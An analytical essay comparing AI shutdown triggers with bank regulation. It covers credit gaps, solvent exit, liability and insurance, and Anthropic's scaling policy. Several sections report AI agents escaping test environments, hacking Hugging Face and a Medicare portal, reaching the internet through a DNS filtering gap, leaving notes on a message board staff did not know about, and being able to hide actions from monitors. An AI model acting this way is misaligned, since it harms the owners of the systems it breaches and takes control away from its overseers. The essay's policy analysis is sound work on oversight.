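In *Towards a Macroprudential Framework for Financial Supervision and Regulation?* (2003), Claudio Borio, for many years an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, gave a more general explanation for why such measures are late. In a boom, house prices rise, so mortgages look well secured. Few borrowers default, so banks make profits and their capital grows. The banks' own estimates of risk, which rely heavily on recent experience, fall. Banks then lend more, which pushes prices up further. Risk builds up during the boom and becomes visible only when the boom ends. Borio later called this the paradox of financial instability, because the system looks strongest when it is most fragile.

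A bank in 2006 had growing profits, a rising share price and a growing stock of bad mortgages, all for the same reason. This is very close to what people fear about AI developers, so danger that grows with success doesn't by itself distinguish AI from banking.

Bank regulators responded by looking for something that rises during a boom. The measure they settled on is the credit-to-GDP gap. To calculate it, they add up what households and businesses owe, divide the total by the country's annual output, and subtract the long-run trend of that ratio. If the gap is more than 2 percentage points, the international guidelines suggest that banks should hold extra capital, up to a maximum of 2.5 percent of their risk-weighted assets when the gap reaches 10 points. In between, the amount rises in a straight line:

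suggested extra capital = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

Suppose credit is 166 percent of output and the trend is 160 percent. The gap is 6 points, so the suggested extra capital is 1.25 percent. Regulators can choose a different figure, but they are expected to take the guide into account and explain their decision.

The gap has its own problems. In a long boom the trend rises too, so the gap can shrink while debt is still growing. Officials also have to be willing to impose costs on banks when everything seems to be going well. The Federal Reserve kept the American buffer at zero throughout the years before the 2023 failures. Raising it would have made banks stronger in general, but the gap was not designed to detect Silicon Valley Bank's weakness. Most of the bank's bonds had government backing, and they lost value because interest rates rose, not because of a boom in bad lending.

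Mehta proposes an AI version of the credit gap called the Capability Surge Index. It would track how quickly the largest developers' combined effective compute-at-risk, Mehta's measure of potential damage, has grown over a period of weeks or a few quarters. Two faster signals would supplement it: whether a model has crossed a preset danger threshold, and how steeply scores are rising on standard tests of AI agents. As with the credit gap, officials would have to respond to the index in public but could use their own judgement about how far to tighten the rules.

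Mehta concedes that the index can't distinguish a real acceleration from a competitive race or the spread of an idea between companies. Similarly, the credit gap can't distinguish a dangerous boom from healthy growth in lending. Mehta still thinks both are useful because they force officials to explain their decisions.

A bigger difficulty is that the extra controls relax when growth stops, even though the models are still just as capable. If the combined score doubles from 10 to 20 in one quarter and then stays at 20, the growth rate falls from 100 percent to zero and the controls relax. Regulators have a good reason to release banks' extra capital after a boom, because the losses it was meant for have arrived and the banks need it. A plateau in AI does not make existing models less dangerous. Mehta's other requirements for individual models would remain in place, but Mehta's main argument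 for relaxing the extra controls is that rules that visibly loosen in quiet periods are more likely to survive a change of government. That may be true, but this political argument has little to do with whether the models have become safer.

A developer that expects tighter rules after a capability milestone may rush to get there first or hide how close it is, whereas no bank is in a hurry to fall below 2 percent. Mehta would reduce this temptation by tightening the rules gradually, basing them mostly on past averages, and backing them with audits and penalties. Sudden jumps would still need a faster response, so crossing a danger threshold could tighten the controls immediately, which keeps one of the sharp triggers that the design is otherwise meant to avoid.

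### Closing a bank that can still pay

Some banks also have to plan for closing while they are healthy. Since 1 October 2025, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has required smaller British banks and building societies to prepare for a solvent exit. This means ending their deposit-taking business in an orderly way while they can still pay everyone they owe. The rules exclude the largest banks, whose failure the resolution regime is meant to handle.

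Each firm has to keep an analysis of how it would leave, even if it doesn't intend to. The analysis covers the steps, the possible obstacles, the cost, who would make the decision, and which indicators would show that it was time to consider leaving. If leaving becomes a reasonable prospect, the firm writes a more detailed plan. It then repays its depositors or transfers them to another bank, and finally gives up its permission to take deposits.

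In some ways this is a better model for an AI shutdown plan than a living will. The managers are still in charge and the firm still has money, so it can act before anyone forces it to. The indicators can also be broader than a capital ratio. A bank might watch for signs that its parent company no longer wants to fund it, or that its business can't earn enough to cover its costs.

But these are all signs that the bank is struggling or that its owners have lost interest. The rules are meant to make managers act while the bank still has enough money to pay everyone. They give a bank no reason to leave the market in its best year, which is when the hypothetical developer would need to stop.

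### OpenAI's August pause

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, along with four other services. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the agents had been working together for months beforehand. According to OpenAI staff, the agents had left one another notes on a message board that nobody at the company knew about.

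OpenAI immediately halted research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then restarted the work piece by piece. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the hack, might have reached the Critical level of cybersecurity capability defined in its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*. If a model reaches that level, OpenAI must have strong enough safeguards in place during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. Forlini describes this as a commitment to pause development while the company works out those safeguards.

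On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI used the time to strengthen the barriers around its research systems, attack them to look for weaknesses, and extend its monitoring. Other research and product work continued, and customers could still use the models already on sale.

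It is hard to tell whether the hack or the threshold set off the pause. OpenAI's announcement mentions both but doesn't date the two weeks. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) puts the company's first halt in July, before the finding about Astra, but that could be the immediate halt on runs that used tools. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The safest conclusion is that the written threshold was one cause among several.

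The threshold led OpenAI to act before the evidence was complete. OpenAI tightened its monitoring of Astra because of the preliminary finding, and confirmed only on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, that the model met the Critical level. This compares well with the bank rules, which let Silicon Valley Bank keep its top rating while the notes to its accounts showed a loss nearly as large as its equity.

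The end of the pause was less clear-cut than the start of a bank closure. OpenAI did not specify a test result that its systems had to reach before training could restart. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was a significant amount of other work, some of it on Astra. Smaller runs continued so the company could study how the models behaved.

OpenAI did set a more exact trigger for individual runs. Automated monitors now watch for signs that a model is stealing data, gaining access it shouldn't have or trying to defeat its safeguards. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting a problem. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, staff get another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

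### The September pause

The new arrangements were soon tested. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model was practising search tasks on a stored copy of the web, with no access to the live internet. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches website names to network addresses, and used it to contact a public chatbot. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the run lasted about two hours too long.

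OpenAI then widened the stop to all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and to any other use of them with tools. It explained the decision by referring to its safety case, the written argument for why the training was safe enough to run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's report as saying that the safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", but the model had just done so. The company had also assumed that its monitors would detect any successful attempt, and they did detect this one.

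A failed assumption is a different kind of trigger from a capability threshold. OpenAI had written down what had to be true for the training to be safe, and one of those assumptions proved false, so nobody had to measure how dangerous the model was. The company considered the incident less serious than earlier ones, according to a Chinese newspaper report, 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), so in this case the trigger worked before anyone had suffered serious harm. The report also says that ChatGPT and the service that gives other companies access to OpenAI's models kept running normally.

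This time OpenAI did set conditions for restarting. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap and attack its own systems again to look for others. Teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The headings of OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* list escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and communication between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. OpenAI abandoned the run that had caused the incident and planned a new one.

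OpenAI both set these conditions and judged that it had met them. There is some reason to want an outside check. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organizations, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

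The company has since made stopping faster. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) describes a system called Control Room, which can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If Control Room fails, the output of the most capable research models stops too. If a model reaches the internet, the work pauses automatically.

OpenAI also proposed a change that would make triggers less important. Training usually continues until someone finds a reason to stop it. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the pause, argues that developers should instead need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Training would stop unless someone had written down good reasons to continue. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases, and accepts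 that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

### What eventually forces a stop

The two pauses show that a developer can stop for safety reasons while its business is doing well. They don't show that a developer has to stop, because in August and September OpenAI's own staff decided when to stop and when to start again.

A bank's managers have less choice about whether to close. Losses reduce equity and frighten depositors, and eventually the bank can't pay the people who ask for their money. The managers may have to close the bank even if they are sure it is sound. Closure can be delayed for a long time, as it was in the savings and loan crisis, when regulators let insolvent lenders stay open for years. A government can also rescue the bank, but then someone outside the bank has to decide to pay for it, and usually wants changes in return.

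A developer with a dangerous model faces no similar financial pressure. The stops did cost OpenAI money. Experts told Forlini that the computing needed to investigate the July hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, and OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing that the monitored work uses. But its products stayed on sale, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both heading towards stock market listings. If a more capable model brings in more customers and investors, the developer can afford to train an even more capable one.

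A good counterargument is that money also pays for safety. A rich company can afford monitoring and a pause of a few weeks, while one that is nearly broke might not. Growing resources are dangerous only if the company spends them on capability faster than on safeguards, and its finances don't determine whether it will.

Courts could apply outside pressure. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped test environments, and is seeking an order requiring safeguards. A developer might also run out of money and have to stop. But lawsuits generally follow harm or a near miss, and a developer with harmless models could run out of money just as easily as one with dangerous models.

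The difference is therefore narrower than the original claim. Banks and AI developers can both look healthiest when they are most dangerous, and official measures can miss the danger in both. But a bank's bad loans eventually come due, and when borrowers don't repay, the loss appears and the bank has to find the money. A dangerous model has no such deadline, so its developer can keep running it for years, making more money each year, unless someone decides to stop it or the model causes enough damage that others step in.

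That makes the written trigger more important, and developers mostly write their own. OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of the internal group that oversees the Preparedness Framework, although a board committee oversees their decisions. The company was also rewriting the framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), just as one of its most important thresholds came into use for the first time. OpenAI had sensible reasons to rewrite it, since the July hack had exposed risks during training that the old version handled poorly, but a bank whose equity has fallen to 3 percent can't change the 2 percent threshold.

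OpenAI has since called for thresholds that several companies would share. Its proposal, as summarized in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), would require developers to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. One test of whether a model had reached a threshold would be perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts text. Perplexity would at least reflect growing capability that doesn't appear in a developer's accounts. But a model that predicts text better is not necessarily more dangerous, and OpenAI has not yet proposed a number.

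## Financial losses and physical harm

When regulators close a bank too late, the loss grows, but it is still a sum of money, and the authorities can decide afterwards who pays it. Bank resolution depends on this. If an AI model helped someone make a biological weapon, a late response would lead to deaths, and the authorities could not transfer that harm to the developer's investors.

Banking crises damage people's health as well as their finances, and many AI incidents so far have caused repairable damage, so the contrast between the two is less sharp than it sounds.

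### How a bank absorbs a loss of 15

Suppose the invented bank's loans lose 15 before regulators act. The bank now has assets of 85 and owes 92 to its depositors and bondholders, so it is insolvent by 7.

In resolution, the authorities cancel the shareholders' stake of 8 and write off 7 of the debt. They convert the other 5 into new shares, which makes the bondholders the bank's owners.

| Item | Before the loss | After the loss | After resolution |
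|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 85 | 85 |
| Deposits | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Write-down debt | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Equity | 8 | −7 | 5 |

Regulators call this a bail-in because the bank's own investors cover the loss, rather than the public, as in a bailout. The bank has equity of 5.9 percent of its assets, enough for the top category in the simplified table of capital ratios, even though nobody has put in new money and none of its loans have recovered. The authorities have only changed who has a claim on what. If they do it over a weekend, depositors can use their cards as usual on Monday. The bondholders have lost money, but they chose to buy the bonds and earned interest for taking the risk.

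A loss of 25 would use up all 20 of the bank's loss-absorbing capacity and leave assets of 75 against deposits of 80. If the deposits are insured, the FDIC covers the missing 5. The money comes from a fund that banks pay into, so thousands of other banks share the loss.

Central-bank lending is for a different problem, a shortage of cash. If depositors ask for 40 and the bank has only 10 in cash, the central bank can lend it the other 30 and take some of its loans as security. The bank has to repay the money, so the lending doesn't erase its losses, but it does spare the bank from selling good loans quickly at low prices, which would add to those losses. A central bank can lend very large amounts because it creates the money it lends.

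### Harm outside the balance sheet

Very little of this helps the people an AI model might hurt. Suppose criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital has to cancel operations. The patients never dealt with the developer, earned no interest for taking the risk, and had no chance to withdraw when things began to look bad. They could sue, but they would have to show that the developer was at fault, and any money would arrive years later.

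Money also can't undo some kinds of harm. Courts can compensate a family for a death, but they can't reverse it. The theft of model weights is irreversible in another way, because the stolen copy will still run after the developer switches off every model on its own servers. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) warns that the damage could be catastrophic if someone stole an advanced AI system and used it to speed up work on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The harm might come years later, when the developer's own business is in good order.

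Mehta makes a similar point about central banks, which act as lenders of last resort by lending when nobody else will. If banks' buffers fail, a central bank can flood the financial system with cash. Mehta sees no equivalent remedy for a misaligned AI system that has spread, so the precautions taken beforehand matter more.

This is true mainly of very large harms. Emergency measures for AI do exist, and Mehta's proposal includes prepared plans for isolating networks and cutting off access. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face detected and contained the activity, according to the AI Incident Database. But these measures require skilled people and time, and responding to a pathogen would also require vaccines and hospital beds. No agency can produce more of these overnight the way a central bank can create money.

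### The judgment-proof problem

An ordinary lender can't lose more than it has lent, so the invented bank can lose at most 100. Regulators can therefore work out roughly how large a buffer it needs. An AI developer's balance sheet doesn't limit the harm its models might do to other people.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Steven Shavell, 1986) analyzes what happens when possible harm exceeds a company's assets. A person or company is judgment-proof if they can't pay in full what a court orders them to pay. Someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because $30,000 is all they can lose. An electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the company can lose only $100 million. Companies in this position take on risky activities they should avoid and spend too little on safety.

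A later paper, Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), sets out the difference as two sums. Society would want the company to choose the level of care that makes this as small as possible:

cost of care + probability of harm × size of harm

The company instead minimizes this:

cost of care + probability of harm × (its assets or the harm, whichever is smaller)

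Suppose an AI developer with $100 billion in assets wants to release a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $1 billion because it can't pay more than its assets. If the release would earn it $3 billion, it has a financial reason to go ahead. A safeguard costing $0.8 billion that halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $5 billion but save the developer only $0.5 billion, so the developer wouldn't buy it.

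That example assumes strict liability, where the developer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. If a court would accept the safeguard as reasonable care, buying it removes the developer's expected payment of $1 billion, so the safeguard is worth its $0.8 billion cost. Shavell concludes that the judgment-proof problem is less severe under negligence for this reason. In this example, the problem returns if the safeguard costs $2 billion.

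Courts then have to decide what reasonable care means for AI. Kierans and colleagues mention a 1932 American case about a tugboat with no working radio. Most tugboats had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a radio was cheap compared with the lost cargo. By the same logic, an AI developer couldn't defend itself just by showing that its rivals were equally careless, and a court might hold it to published safety standards that are officially voluntary.

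Bank shareholders also have a judgment-proof problem, since they can lose only what their shares are worth. Shavell notes that government deposit insurance can make this worse if a risky bank pays the same premium as a safe one. Capital rules help by making owners put more of their own money at stake, so equity discourages risk as well as paying for losses. A rule that made AI developers put more money at stake could also discourage risk, even where the money could never repair the harm.

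The calculation leaves out motives other than money. Many managers would spend more than it predicts because they don't want to hurt anyone, and some because they fear prison. Shavell includes criminal liability among the possible remedies.

### Deaths after banking crises

A defender of the bank comparison could object that financial losses also kill people. The review *Mental health outcomes in times of economic recession* summarizes work by Reeves and colleagues, which found that suicide rates rose by 6.5 percent in Europe, 4.5 percent in Canada and 4.8 percent in the United States after the start of the recession that followed the 2008 crisis. *Predicting Suicide in Counties* cites an estimate of 10,000 additional suicides. A later review, *Effects of the COVID-19 pandemic and previous pandemics, epidemics and economic crises*, covered 37 studies of suicide and the 2008 crisis. Nineteen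 found an increase across the whole population, and some of the others found one in particular groups, such as men or the unemployed.

*Can a bank crisis break your heart?* (Stuckler, Meissner and King, 2008) estimates from 1960–2002 data that a system-wide banking crisis raises deaths from heart disease by 6.4 percent in rich countries, with a plausible range of 2.5 to 10.2 percent. The estimate for poor countries is nearly four times as large. These figures already allow for changes in the wider economy, which suggests that the panic itself causes some of the deaths.

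Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues (2025), in *Lives versus Livelihoods*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the United States. They compared how severely the recession hit 741 local labour markets with how death rates changed there. For each percentage point that local unemployment rose between 2007 and 2009, the age-adjusted death rate fell by 0.5 percent. National unemployment rose by 4.6 points, which implies that the annual death rate fell by 2.3 percent, and the effect lasted at least ten years. About 2.4 million Americans died each year at the time, so this amounts to roughly 55,000 fewer deaths a year.

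Suicide was among the causes of death that fell. Three-quarters of the total reduction came from people aged 65 and over, few of whom had jobs to lose, so extra time to exercise while out of work probably doesn't explain it. Finkelstein and colleagues estimate that cleaner air, which resulted from factories and traffic slowing down, explains at least a fifth of the effect and perhaps all of it. Of the more than 300 experts they surveyed, half predicted that the recession had raised mortality and only 27 percent predicted that it had lowered it.

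The studies may disagree because they measure different things. A before-and-after comparison of suicide rates can pick up other changes from the same period. Comparing places avoids much of that problem but misses anything that affected the whole country at once, such as the stock market collapse, an example Finkelstein and colleagues give. A financial panic could therefore have harmed people everywhere while slower local economies made the air healthier. None of the studies measures what happens when a single bank fails and the authorities resolve it well.

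Bank failures can therefore cause physical harm as well as financial losses, though their overall effect on mortality is uncertain. But it takes time for a bank's losses to put someone out of work and for unemployment to damage that person's health, and governments can use that time to reduce the harm. A study of men in 20 European Union countries, included in the review of 37 studies, found that job losses affected suicide risk and that more spending on programmes to help people back into work reduced it. Keeping deposits safe and payments running should help for similar reasons. With a pathogen or an attack on a hospital, there may be much less time to prevent deaths after the first failure.

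### The Medicare breach

People who doubt that AI is so different from banking can point out that many AI failures so far have been limited. One example is the breach of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents the government released to parliament.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked some of the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another government health body, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. OpenAI later told the Australian government that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password. The agent read parts of internal program files, obtained a list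 of files, and created a small test file.

OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or passwords, deleted anything, or given itself continuing access. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, saying much the same about personal information. The agency that runs Medicare could fix the weakness, and no patient is known to have been harmed.

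Some researchers doubted that it was a hack. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, found that the portal's code sent visitors to a page that needed no login, and that the files the agent supposedly wrote to the server may have been ordinary chart images. Documents released later make the innocent explanation less likely. OpenAI's email describes running instructions on the server, and the agency's security team confirmed a vulnerability. Martin also cites the research lab Transluce, which reported that related agents were using real attack techniques on other websites in the same period.

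The delay in reporting the breach is more worrying than the damage. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs, but didn't email the agency until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. If the agent had copied patient records and posted them online, they would have been public for twelve weeks before anyone responsible for them knew. The breach was repairable because of what the agent happened to take. A shutdown plan that waited for evidence of harm would have started in August at the earliest.

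The harm in other cases is harder to repair. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports that OpenAI faces several lawsuits from people who say that relatives harmed or killed themselves after using ChatGPT. The courts will have to decide how far the chatbot was responsible.

### Insurance, reserves and nuclear power

If a developer can't pay for the harm it might cause, the government could require it to buy insurance. In the earlier example, a fairly priced policy covering the whole $1 trillion would cost $10 billion, the expected harm. A developer that hoped to earn $3 billion would no longer release the model. The safeguard would also become worthwhile, because it would cost $0.8 billion and cut the premium by $5 billion.

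But this works only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguard is in place and effective. If it can't, a careful developer pays the same premium as a careless one, and both know that the insurer will pay for an accident. Shavell shows that compulsory insurance can then make companies less careful than they would be with their own assets at risk. An AI insurer would struggle because the field hasn't agreed on how to measure danger and has no long record of disasters to base premiums on. Insurers also probably couldn't cover $1 trillion for one company.

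Requiring developers to hold minimum reserves keeps their own money at stake, which avoids the problem of an insurer that can't observe how careful they are. But a reserve requirement is a blunt way to exclude companies. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars in losses but has an expected loss of only about $100,000, because accidents are unlikely. A rule demanding $2 million in assets would shut out some owners who could easily afford the expected loss. A reserve large enough to cover an AI catastrophe would shut out every developer, while a smaller one would mostly favour the biggest.

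American nuclear power is an example of a compromise. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each operator buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute to a second layer of compensation. Kierans and colleagues explain that the law caps the industry's liability at the most insurance available to it. Victims should get paid quickly, but the cap doesn't limit the damage an accident could do. If the damage exceeds the cap, victims depend on Congress for further compensation.

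The shared layer resembles deposit insurance, and it gives each operator a reason to care whether the others are safe. It would be weaker in AI, because only a handful of companies would share a loss. Mehta also lists dependencies that developers share, including cloud providers, software tools and overlapping training data, so one flaw could lead to claims against several members at once.

A liability cap also creates a judgment-proof problem by law, because an operator has no financial reason to worry about damage above the cap. The United States therefore relies on federal licensing and inspection, rather than insurance, to keep reactors safe, and inspectors can order a plant to shut down before anything has gone wrong. Kierans and colleagues propose offering AI developers limited liability as an incentive to meet demanding documentation standards. They also want to apply to AI the rule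 that a nuclear operator remains liable for what others do if its security was inadequate. A developer would then have to pay for harm done with stolen model weights, at least up to what it owns, which would give it a reason to protect them.

Insurance and reserves could compensate victims and make some developers more careful. They would help most with moderate harms, such as the cost of cleaning up after an intrusion, where the developer can pay and the victim can recover.

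### Stopping before the harm

A shutdown plan has to take effect before harms that money can't repair occur, which is a stricter requirement than banks face. Bank regulators also try to act early, but when they are late, bondholders and the insurance fund absorb the losses. A developer that stops late can't recover weights or lives already lost, though it may still prevent further damage and can warn the people affected much faster than OpenAI did in Australia.

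Stopping early means stopping on weaker evidence, so some pauses will turn out to have been unnecessary. The harm from a pause is usually limited to lost money and time. Suppose a pause costs $200 million and would prevent a $1 trillion harm if that harm was coming. The pause is worth its cost if the chance of the harm is more than 1 in 5,000.

Nobody can measure probabilities as small as 1 in 5,000, and a developer that paused at every risk of that size might spend most of its time paused. This is a reason to prefer triggers that don't depend on an estimate, such as the failure of an assumption, which led to OpenAI's September pause.

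The same arithmetic is a reason not to let the developer alone decide when to pause. With $100 billion to lose, the developer would break even on the pause only when the chance of harm reached 1 in 500. On financial grounds alone, it would therefore accept ten times as much risk as the public should before stopping.

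## Who gains when one company stops

If an AI developer pauses as early as the public would want, its rivals can keep working, and some of the activity it gave up may move to them. When a bank fails, regulators want its customers to move elsewhere, but in AI a similar shift could cancel the benefit of stopping.

### Where a failed bank's customers go

A bank's failure usually wipes out its shareholders and moves its customers to a sounder bank. The FDIC's weekend sales are meant to work this way. The buyer gains business, but the customers are also better off.

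This works less well when depositors can't tell which banks are sound. Other banks had unrecorded bond losses like those of Silicon Valley Bank, and its failure made their customers nervous too. Signature Bank closed two days later. Protecting every depositor at the two banks cost the insurance fund more than $20 billion, according to Zhang, compared with about $1 billion or less in a typical year.

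*Contagion and Competitive Intraindustry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements* (Lang and Stulz, 1992) reports that when a company announces bankruptcy, its competitors' shares lose 1 percent of their value on average. The loss is larger in industries with heavy debts and in those where competitors' shares normally rise and fall with the bankrupt company's. Investors seem to treat the bankruptcy as bad news about the whole industry.

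Rivals can also gain by picking up the bankrupt company's customers, especially in an industry with only a few large firms. A later study, *Industry contagion in loan spreads*, found that companies pay more for loans in the two years around a rival's bankruptcy filing, but that the effect is weaker in concentrated industries. Cheng and McDonald's *Industry structure and ripple effects of bankruptcy announcements* compared two industries with very different structures and found that surviving airlines' shares gained from bankruptcies, while surviving railroads' shares lost.

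Frontier AI has only a few large companies, so these studies suggest that rivals would benefit if one developer left the market. They are less relevant to a pause, because a developer that pauses may return in two weeks with the same staff and customers.

Bank regulators want a failed bank's customers to move to other banks, but they worry about alarm spreading to those banks. With AI, the worry is instead that customers will move to a less careful developer, and some alarm would be welcome if it made other developers check their own systems.

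### A test for a lone pause

Zhang compares regulating banks one at a time to squeezing a half-inflated balloon and noticing only the side that has gone flat. A simple test shows when the same thing would happen with an AI pause. Call the developer that pauses A and its rival B. Let r be each company's risk per unit of activity, and let s be the share of A's paused activity that moves to B. For every unit that A gives up, the pause removes a risk of r_A and adds a risk of s × r_B. Total risk falls only if:

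r_A > s × r_B

The numbers here are invented, and the first row shows an orderly bank failure for comparison.

| Case | r_A | r_B | s | Risk removed | Risk added | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weak bank's customers all move to a sounder bank | 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 | 1.0 | Falls by 1.0 |
| An AI developer pauses and 40 percent of its activity moves to a riskier rival | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 | Falls by 0.2 |
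| An AI developer pauses and 80 percent of its activity moves to a riskier rival | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.6 | Rises by 0.6 |

If company B is twice as risky as company A, a pause by A helps only if less than half of A's activity moves to B. If B is no riskier than A, the pause helps as long as some of the activity stops.

"Activity" covers several things that move at different speeds. Customers can switch in a day if a developer withdraws the model they use, but they keep that model during a pause in training. Researchers take longer to change jobs, and careful ones may make their new employer more careful. B can take the technical lead without gaining any customers or researchers, because it only has to keep working while A is paused. A two-week halt to training should therefore have a much lower s than a permanent withdrawal.

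Nobody has measured r for any developer, and companies will be tempted to choose flattering numbers. If two developers each think the other is twice as risky, and each expects 80 percent of its activity to move to the other if it pauses, both will conclude that they should keep going. At least one of them must be wrong, and if they are equally risky, a pause by either one would cut the risk from the paused activity by a fifth.

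The test leaves out what A does during the pause. A might come back with better safeguards, or fall so far behind that it can no longer do useful safety research on the most capable models. The test also assumes that the pause doesn't change B's behaviour, which matters a great deal if B is already large. Suppose B starts with as much activity as A, so that total risk is 1 + 2 = 3. When 80 percent of A's activity moves to B, B has 1.8 units and total risk rises to 3.6. But if the pause worries B or its regulators enough that B's risk per unit falls by more than a sixth, from 2 to below 1.67, total risk falls below 3.

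A change in B's behaviour could also increase the risk. When only 40 percent moves, total risk falls to 2.8, but that reduction disappears if B sees a chance to take the lead and becomes just over 7 percent riskier.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whether or not other developers did the same. This was in effect a promise to pause whatever its rivals did. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed that commitment. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company said that this had not happened yet but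 was likely enough to prepare for.

In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. It had hoped that a model crossing a capability threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the safeguards needed for later models might be impossible for one company to build. RAND, a research organization, had said that its highest standard for protecting model weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible".

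Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets out what the company will do in three situations involving competitors.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, for as long as it thinks it has a significant lead |
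| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | Match or exceed those competitors' safety efforts, and delay as needed until it does |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

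A highly capable model is, roughly, one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that has helped double the pace of AI progress.

The first two rows are close to a verbal statement of the displacement test. If no competitor is near, nobody equally capable can take over the activity, so s is low. If all the competitors are careful, r_B is low. Anthropic makes no promise to delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is the case where a lone pause might backfire under the test.

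The burden of proof matters as much as the conditions. Anthropic must delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and it admits that it will often lack the information. When it can't tell, the policy doesn't require it to stop. In a line added in April, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but the decision remains its own.

### Whether the old promise was worth keeping

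The old promise was weaker than many people thought. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI, points out that it had an escape clause. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being close to causing a global catastrophe. The second let it lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic has since replaced its strict future requirements with weaker ones, which it will strengthen if its rivals are careful or far behind.

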